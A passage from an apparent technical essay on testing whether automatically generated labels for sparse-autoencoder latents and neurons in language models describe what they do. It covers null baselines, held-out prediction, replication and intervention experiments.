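The team next paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. The best pairs correlated at about 0.80, so even they shared only about 64% of their variance. The team then looked for pictures with a high value on one dimension of a pair and a low value on the other. The human dimension for animals was consistently high for animals, but its network counterpart was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. In another pair, the human dimension was high for string, while the network dimension was also high for objects that were not string-like, possibly because they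 were thin and curved.

The earlier checks missed this because they mostly examined cases where the label was likely to fit. A generator that maximises the "animal" dimension produces the most extreme examples, and a heat map shows which part of a given picture matters. Neither method tests whether some ordinary animals score low on the dimension. The human dimension made it possible to look for such animals because it came from separate data and had a value for every object.

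Mahner and colleagues illustrate the divergence with three pairs of dimensions, and they chose the pictures on which each pair disagreed most, so the comparison does not show how many labels were wrong. A network dimension can also differ from a human one and still be labelled correctly, because the human dimension is itself a model's output, not a definition of "animal". But a dimension that is very low for some animals and high for cages is a poor detector of animals, however "animal" is defined.

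### When several readers agree

If three explainers separately give a latent the same label, that label is probably better than one proposed by a single explainer. How much better depends on whether their errors share a cause. Suppose each explainer is right 70% of the time, and that explainers who are wrong about a latent all give it the same wrong label. If the errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and all three are wrong with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$, so when they agree, they are right $0.343/0.370 \approx 93\%$ of the time. If the errors share a cause, so that the explainers are always right or wrong together, they agree on every latent but are right only 70% of the time.

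Different language models may make the same errors for several reasons. They may receive the same unrepresentative excerpts, and because their training text overlaps, they may default to the same familiar concepts. They may also all tend to describe a text's subject and miss a pattern in its spelling.

Kim and colleagues used agreement among explainers in DECODE, their tool for finding failures in automatic labelling. They applied it to 16,384 SAE latents from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described every latent. The tool splits the descriptions into phrases, clusters phrases with similar meanings and computes

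$$S = \frac{1}{3} \sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\, w_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in cluster $k$ and $w_k$ is the total weight of its phrases. Each explainer has a weight of 1 to share among its phrases. If all three give one phrase and the phrases match, $S$ is 1, and if only two match, $S$ is 1/3. The formula contains the descriptions and nothing about the latent, so three identical mistakes also score 1. Kim and colleagues recognise that consensus may reflect shared biases, and they therefore also display three scores of how well each description distinguishes activating text.

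Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours with the tool. They compared latents and descriptions with excerpts of activating text and placed latents in five categories. Each made 138 to 168 judgements, which classifiers then extended to the full set:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation: no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
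| Missed syntax: descriptions omit a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context: descriptions omit a topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting: two latents divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts agreed that somewhat under half of the latents had no coherent pattern, though each of those latents had three descriptions. They disagreed much more about what the descriptions had missed. The categories also limit the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a latent with several distinct concepts, or one best described by its effect on the output, might need its own category. In this scheme, such a latent could easily be labelled "noisy".

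Accurate descriptions of individual latents can still give a wrong overall picture, as one example of incoherent splitting shows. One latent was active on words starting with "sta", including "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". The first seemed to cover every word with that prefix except "state", so, as in feature absorption, it would miss one of the prefix's most common words. Both descriptions were accurate, so three explainers could have agreed on each of them and deserved the top score. The expert noticed the problem only by reading the excerpts for the two latents side by side.

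Machine-written descriptions also affected what the experts looked for. Expert 2 usually read the consensus phrases before the excerpts. For one latent the phrase was "missing", so the expert searched for that idea, found few matches and judged that the descriptions needed revision. The expert then looked more closely, saw that the excerpts expressed absence in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the judgement. Expert 2 reversed two more decisions for the same reason. The other two experts, who formed a hypothesis from the excerpts first, reversed none for this reason.

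This is an anchoring effect, in which an early piece of information has too much influence on later judgement. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence for it, and the study did not randomise the reading order. The anchor led the expert to reject a good label, although accepting a bad one is probably the more common danger. Expert 1 came close to doing that after failing to find a concept in one latent's excerpts. This expert borrowed "careful examination of records" from the consensus phrases, but went back to the excerpts, found several mismatches and rejected it.

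The three scores were supposed to guard against shared bias, but they had little influence. Two experts largely disregarded them, and the third consulted them to confirm favourable judgements but never changed a judgement because of them. The scores were also not fully independent of the descriptions, because Llama produced both the scores and one of the three descriptions.

To test whether the experts did better than automation, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 latents that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. They measured agreement with this set by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. A rule based on score thresholds reached 0.36, individual experts 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts combined 0.62. The rule's most serious mistake was to classify 58% of the latents that had no coherent pattern as well-explained. The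 experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of these latents. The individual experts' overall scores were low mostly because of the automatic extension, since the categories they had assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65.

These figures depend on a reference set made by one author and a language model. Each judged the latents separately, and the author then read the model's reasons before deciding on the final category. Those reasons could have anchored the author's decisions, which is the same problem the study warns about. It seems safe to conclude that people catch many empty latents that pass the scoring, but the exact size of their advantage is uncertain.

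### Labels that are only for exposition

Researchers can reply to all these objections that their results do not depend on the labels. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, the factor analysis of 60 language models' scores on 44 tasks, describes the names of its eight factors as "used only for exposition", since every analysis uses the factor loadings and factor scores.

Some of the results don't depend on the names given to the factors. One tool predicts how a new model will do on all 44 tasks from its scores on 12 of them. It estimates the model's position on the eight factors and multiplies this by the loadings. In a test on 20 held-out models, the mean squared error was 0.095 on standardised scores. The factors are also fairly stable. When the team removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared with little change. To choose the number of factors, the team used the eigenvalue rule that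 Preacher and MacCallum advise against, along with a threshold for explained variance, but solutions with fewer or more factors looked worse in its tests.

The defence fails when a conclusion depends on what a factor's name means. The paper compares its factors with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models, and concludes that human raters undervalue factual precision. Its evidence is that one factor, "precision and fidelity", correlates only weakly with the Arena ratings across 13 models. That factor loads at 0.78 on SQuALity, a task on summarising long texts. Its next highest loadings are 0.49 on a mathematics test and 0.41 on a reading test. Since the tasks are standardised and the factors uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of a task's variance that the factor explains, which is 61% for SQuALity and at most 24% for any other task. Another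 analyst could reasonably call the factor "summarising long texts". The same correlation would then suggest that raters seldom ask for long summaries, and would imply nothing about how they value precision.

The name "social and ethical judgment" has even weaker support. The factor's highest loading is 0.38, on a task about offensive comments, so it explains about 14% of the variance in that task. The second-highest loading is 0.33, on a test of general knowledge. The team reports that different language models propose consistent names for the factors, but the models all work from the same lists of high-loading tasks, so their names would be just as likely to agree if the lists were misleading.

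A simple way to check whether a conclusion depends on the names is to replace each name with a number and reread it. "Factor 7 correlates weakly with Arena ratings" still makes sense, but "people undervalue precision" becomes "people undervalue factor 7", which is meaningless. The check also applies to decisions. A developer who runs 12 models on a new task and uses the loadings to predict how the remaining models will perform doesn't need names, but one who picks a model for its high score on "social and ethical judgment" is relying on the name alone.

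Results that pass the check can still depend on the dataset. When the team fitted the factors to earlier models and applied them to newer ones, the mean error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. Tom Swift planned something similar, a formula for the total cost of a box based on compactness, intensity and shortness. The formula might have worked tolerably for his 63 boxes whatever he called the components. But the names would have misled a colleague who later read that cost depends on "intensity" and assumed that a dense metal must be expensive.

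People often search large SAE dictionaries by label, so the labels determine which latents they measure. An analyst might search for "deception", measure how often the resulting latents are active, and report only those numbers. The numbers would leave out a latent that responds to deception if an explainer had labelled it "theatrical dialogue" based on examples that were mostly scenes from plays.

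## Testing whether a label describes the model

If an explainer has mislabelled a deception latent as "theatrical dialogue", an analyst can find the mistake only by working out what the label predicts and checking those predictions. The easiest check is whether the label predicts the latent's activity on examples the explainer was not given, which catches labels that fit only the examples used to write them. Comparing the result with a *null baseline*, the score that the same procedure gives where there is nothing to find, catches scores that almost any label would get. Repeating the work with new seeds, data and analysts shows whether a finding was an accident of a single run. Changing the latent and watching the output shows whether the model uses the activity that the label describes.

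Passing a stronger test does not make up for failing a weaker one, because a latent can change the output just as its label predicts and still be active on many things the label leaves out.

### Prediction on unseen examples

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed that OpenAI's simulation scores, which measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, can miss substantial errors in the description. They randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the team tested whether the neuron activated on each one in a sentence. They also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description.

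Here the description is used to predict when the neuron activates, so precision is the share of phrases fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating phrases that fit the description. Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions carry information. But these neurons came from the 0.6% of the model's neurons with the highest simulation scores, and their F1 was almost unrelated to those scores (the correlation was −0.1). The narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation, but an analyst still could not have used the score to pick out the accurate descriptions among these neurons.

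Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. The description fails only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

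so the wrong description nearly always gets a perfect score. A test that draws examples from the description itself would put "2001" in about half of them and find a precision of 0.5.

SAEBench, a common benchmark for SAEs, can have the same problem. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the benchmark's scorer receives fourteen excerpts, four that activate the latent and ten chosen at random. An analyst who wants to test "year 2000 and 2001" should add near misses by hand, such as "1999", "2001" and "2000 people".

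Near misses only help if the description is specific enough to be proven wrong. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron is described as "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether activity on "pasta" counts for or against the description. The analyst should decide before looking at the activations, because afterwards it is easy to count every case as a success.

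When a description predicts badly, either the description or the latent may be at fault. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to tell these apart with several scores:

- *Clarity* tests newly written text. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the score is $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the probability that such a text activates the latent more than an ordinary text does.
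- *Responsiveness* tests existing text. A language model rates samples from the whole range of activations for whether they express the concept, and the same formula compares those that do with those that do not.
- *Purity* uses the same rated samples but penalises strong activations on anything else. It ranks the samples by activation and averages the precision at each one that fits. If the order is fit, other, fit, other, purity is $(1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$.

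One latent in the study is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is only "belt". A language model given this description writes about leather belts, which do not activate the latent, so clarity is low. The existing texts that activate it contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. This pattern suggests that the latent is coherent but its description is imprecise. Another latent responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, and its clarity and purity are both low.

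Low purity alongside an otherwise good description can mean that the latent mixes several concepts, which is how Puri and colleagues read it, or that the description is too narrow. For the "stop" latent discussed earlier, a description that mentioned only "don't" would lose purity on every "won't stop". The analyst can check by rewriting the description to include the cases it missed and scoring it again on new text. The old description was too narrow if one short phrase now covers everything, but the latent is probably mixed if that takes a list of unrelated items.

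These scores also help clarify the earlier disagreement over whether neurons or SAE latents are easier to describe. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, neurons had higher average clarity than SAE latents (0.67 against 0.57), which means they did better on newly written text. The latents did better on existing text, with higher responsiveness (0.78 against 0.74) and purity (0.69 against 0.61). We would expect this pattern if SAE descriptions tend to leave out some necessary context.

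A label can predict a latent's activations well even if the latent is unimportant, so choosing an SAE by its label scores alone can mean choosing a less useful one. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained SAEs on representations of whole documents and tested each label on 30 documents that activated the latent and 30 that did not. On a collection of newsgroup posts, they raised the number of latents that could be active per document from 8 to 32. The share of the dictionary with labels scoring an F1 of at least 0.80 fell from 35% to 14%, but the latents' accuracy at sorting the posts by topic (micro-F1) rose from 0.56 to 0.66.

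### Comparison with a null baseline

A label may predict a latent's activity well because the latent follows something simple in the input that any network would pass along. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights, which were either the models' actual starting weights or new random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they also fed trained models fresh noise each time a word appeared, instead of the word's usual vector.

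Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

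A short calculation shows how a random network can produce latents that are easy to label. Suppose each word's vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which has new directions but the same sparse $z$. An SAE can therefore still find latents for individual words. Real layers are not linear, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear layers seemed to preserve this kind of structure too, and perhaps to add to it.

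Many of the labels from the random models are correct. One latent in a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model is active only on the word "vegetables", and its label mentions that word and scores 0.96. The label is accurate even though the network has learned nothing about vegetables.

Other labels score well even though they are wrong. A latent in the same model is active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". Its label is "polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication", and its score is 0.946. The scorer may have relied on the marked letters always being the same, rather than on the label. An analyst can test this by rescoring the latent with another latent's label. If the score hardly falls, the original score did not measure how well the label fits the latent.

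The trained and random models did differ in other ways. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. $H$ is zero for a latent that is active on a single token. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activity well.

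The experiment therefore shows that a high average score is not evidence that training produced what the labels describe. Heap and colleagues stress that this does not mean SAEs find nothing in trained models. The result also casts more doubt on some labels than others. An untrained network easily yields a latent for "vegetables", so a high score for that label is weak evidence of learning. A latent that is active on many different words for economic growth, and inactive on the same words in other senses, would be much harder to explain without training.

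Earlier work on one-layer models had found clearly different scores for trained and random networks, which fits the gap Heap and colleagues saw in small models. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring pipeline. The "gratitude" label supports that explanation. However, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reproduced the basic finding in a different model. It compared SAEs for trained and random versions of GPT-2, and the random version again produced labels with high detection scores.

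Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random instead. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder direction move only slightly from its start. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
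|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one property of an entity without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The unfrozen half of each restricted SAE still learns, so these SAEs are not pure noise. Even the decoder directions with limited movement only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point, which leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of their squared length free to change. The comparison still shows that ordinary training adds little to these scores. The last row matters most because its test intervenes on the model, and intervention tests need a null baseline as much as prediction tests do.

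Swapping labels between latents tests whether a label fits its own latent better than another one. Randomising the model tests whether the score depends on what the model learned, and randomising the SAE, as Klotz and colleagues did for their matching scores, tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Because these baselines test different things, a report should say what was randomised and give both the original score and the baseline score.

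### Repetition with new seeds, data and analysts

Many latents do not reappear when only the random seed changes, so a label may beat its baseline and still describe a latent found in only one run. A latent that reappears under several seeds is less likely to be an accident of training. Comparing seeds can also reveal problems that the label score misses. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the latents from the random GPT-2 had high detection scores but did not reappear across seeds. A latent found in only one run may still have an accurate label, as the Supreme Court latent did, but claims about the model should not rest on it alone.

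Van der Ben and colleagues found that a new draw of examples can change which latents score best. An analyst who plans to rely on a particular latent should therefore score it on several draws and report the spread. For a safety monitor, some of the new text should come from the kind of conversation the monitor will be used on.

Repeating the labelling with new analysts is harder because an earlier label can anchor them, as it did one of the experts in the study by Kim and colleagues. A *blinded* analyst isn't shown the earlier label, the prompt under study or the concept the researchers hope to find. The analyst's set should also include latents from a random model, so that "no clear pattern" is sometimes the right answer.

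Judging whether two analysts agree also requires blinding, because a judge who knows which labels are paired can easily treat "legal language" and "formal documents" as the same label. One option is to have a third person match ten latents to the second analyst's ten labels, given in random order. Random guessing would produce one correct match on average and four or more about 2% of the time, so seven correct matches would be good evidence that the labels identify their latents. The labels could still be incomplete, since all three people may have read the same unrepresentative excerpts.

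### Intervention

A label can pass all the tests described so far even if the model never uses the latent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore calls labels based on activity "correlational rather than mechanistic". It instead predicts a latent's effect from the model's weights, then removes the latent to check the prediction.

Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts to test whether a model uses neurons in the way their descriptions suggest. If certain neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers chose neurons whose OpenAI descriptions best matched the concept, and ran similar tests for numbers, verbs and places. On most tasks, changing these neurons had no more effect than changing random ones. Changing neurons whose activity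 followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. The descriptions were therefore poor guides to which neurons to edit. However, a single neuron may be too small a unit, as the researchers found no task where changing just one was enough.

Puri and colleagues measure the effect with *faithfulness*. They amplify or reverse a latent by several amounts and count how often the concept appears in the model's text. If $R_0$ is the share of texts with the concept when the latent is off, and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any setting, the score is

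$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

or zero if this is negative. A rise from 2% to 20% would score 0.18. The average was about 0.17 for SAE latents and only 0.01 for neurons. But a label for what activates a latent may be right even when the latent produces something else. Labels made from the words that a latent promotes scored 0.29 on faithfulness, compared with 0.21 for labels from its strongest examples, but did much worse on clarity. The score also misses latents that suppress a concept.

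### Probe prompts and named groups

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, intervene on whole groups of latents and include several of the controls discussed above. They use Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of about 2.5 million transcoder latents. They keep the latents that account for 95% of the total influence in a prompt's attribution graph. A language model then writes four or five *probe prompts* with similar wording but different content. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one is "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

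A single prompt can be misleading. On the original Dallas prompt, one latent peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probe prompts it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before the word "capital" or something closely related. It seems to prepare the model to write "capital". To catch such cases, a program records where each latent peaks on every probe and gives it the first role in this list whose rule it meets:

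- A *dictionary* latent peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes and on no other. One of these is active on "iPhone" wherever it occurs.
- A *say-X* latent peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", from layer 7 onwards. The program names it after a nearby content word, as in "Say (capital)".
- A *relationship* latent is active across much of the prompt without a clear peak.
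- A *concept* latent peaks on several content words. One in a prompt about a painting is active on "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks".

Latents with the same role and the same name form a group. For the Dallas prompt, 458 of 1,182 latents fall into eight groups, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)". Anyone can trace why a latent is in a group, which is an advantage over asking a language model. The roles are a simplification, since clustering the same measurements suggested between eight and thirteen types.

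The names also depend on the prompts. When Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, 15 latents that belonged to "Say (Austin)" in the first belonged to "Say (Sacramento)" in the second. Each name fits its own prompt, but "say a state capital" might describe the latents better.

### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo test the groups by suppressing those for the entity in the prompt and amplifying those for a target entity. If the prompt mentions Dallas and the target is Oakland, the model's answer should change from Austin to Sacramento. They count a swap as successful if the target answer, or in some cases a distinctive part of it, appears in the model's next few words.

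The named groups are compared with two alternatives. Random groups contain as many latents from each layer as the named groups, but none from any group linked to the concepts. High-influence sets contain the top-ranked latents in the graph, up to the same total influence as the named groups. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps.

| Domain | Pairs | Named groups | Random groups | High-influence latents | Named groups, one fixed setting |
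|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 23.5 |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

The named groups do better in every domain, but the result for paintings is weak. The high-influence test covered only 56 of those pairs. On these, the named groups succeeded in 16.1% of cases and the high-influence latents in 7.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.23$). A painter's first name is also a poor target, because "Claude" or "Pablo" has many associations outside painting.

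The headline figures use the best setting for each pair. Each question involves an input, an intermediate step and an answer, such as city, state and capital. Birardi and Paulo try all seven combinations of these and, if none works, search for a better amplification strength. The last column of the table uses all three parts at one fixed strength. For capitals, trying the seven combinations raises success from 31.4% to 69.8%, and searching for a better strength adds only three points. Using the state and capital groups for every pair succeeds 43.6% of the time. That figure is a better guide to what an analyst could expect without knowing in advance which combination will work.

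The random groups also get a search over strengths, but with only three tries per pair instead of seven combinations. Their success rate for capitals also drops puzzlingly from 4.6% at the fixed setting to 0.7% after a search that should only have raised it. Neither problem can explain the gap, because if a random group had seven independent tries, each with a 4.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed for $1 - 0.954^7 \approx 28\%$ of the pairs, far below 69.8%.

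The comparison with high-influence latents is less even because they get only one set per pair. In an earlier version of a test with Dallas as the target, Birardi and Paulo gave the 200 most influential latents the automatic names and tried the same combinations. With this method, the latents succeeded for 82% of the original states, but for only 2% as a single unnamed set. The names are useful for choosing which latents to amplify together. Trying seven unnamed subsets would show how much of the advantage comes from having more tries.

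Dallas is also the only case with groups made by a person. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, swaps succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human-made ones, effectively a tie. The human-made groups needed about four amplified latents per swap, compared with 97 for the automatic ones. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the names among the human-made groups, so that each swap picked its latents by the wrong name, none of the 49 worked.

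Redirecting the model's answer is much stronger evidence that a label is right than removing the answer. At the fixed setting, random groups suppressed the original answer in 74% to 88% of swaps, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the named groups. If switching off a "Texas" group makes "Austin" disappear, that is only weak evidence for the label, because switching off many other sets of latents might do the same.

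The tests in all four domains are in English and require a fact that the model can reach in two steps. All the results come from one small model. The groups might work less well for deception or legal reasoning, where there is often no single word to look for in the answer. The probes do not include near misses, which Birardi and Paulo leave for future work.

### Two labels that predict the same effect

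A successful swap shows that a group of latents can influence the answer in the expected direction. It supports every label that predicts the same change, and usually more than one does. In one failed swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the latents in the "Kansas" group represent cities in Kansas.

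Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the analyst amplifies only the "Kansas" group, and the answer changes from Montpelier to Topeka. If the group represents the state, the model has looked up the capital of Kansas. If it represents cities in Kansas, amplifying it has made all those cities more likely, and the word "capital" in the prompt has made Topeka the most likely of them. Both labels predict the result, so it doesn't support one over the other. Repeating the swap from the 48 other states would not help, because both labels would predict Topeka each time.

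To separate them, the analyst needs a question about the state whose answer is not a city. Vermont is the Green Mountain State and Kansas the Sunflower State, so the analyst could use "The nickname of the state containing Burlington is", provided the model knows both nicknames. The two labels now predict different things:

| Test | If the group represents Kansas | If it represents cities in Kansas |
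|---|---|---|
| Amplify the group, ask for the capital | Topeka | Topeka |
| Amplify the group, ask for the nickname | Sunflower State | Green Mountain State, or a city in Kansas |
| Read "the Kansas wheat harvest" | Active | Mostly inactive |

The analyst should amplify the same latents by the same amount for both questions, because searching for a new strength on the nickname question would give the preferred label extra chances to succeed. The analyst should also leave out the "Topeka" and "Say (Topeka)" groups, which could produce the capital by themselves. If the nickname stays the same, the analyst must check that the amplification still produces Topeka on the capital question, since an intervention that had stopped working would also leave the nickname unchanged. Amplifying random groups by the same amount should not produce "Sunflower State".

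If "Sunflower State" appears, "Kansas" is the better of the two labels, but "states on the Great Plains" might have led to the same prediction. To test that label, the analyst could check whether the group is active on texts about Nebraska, and whether amplifying the group also makes Nebraska's nickname, "Cornhusker State", more likely.
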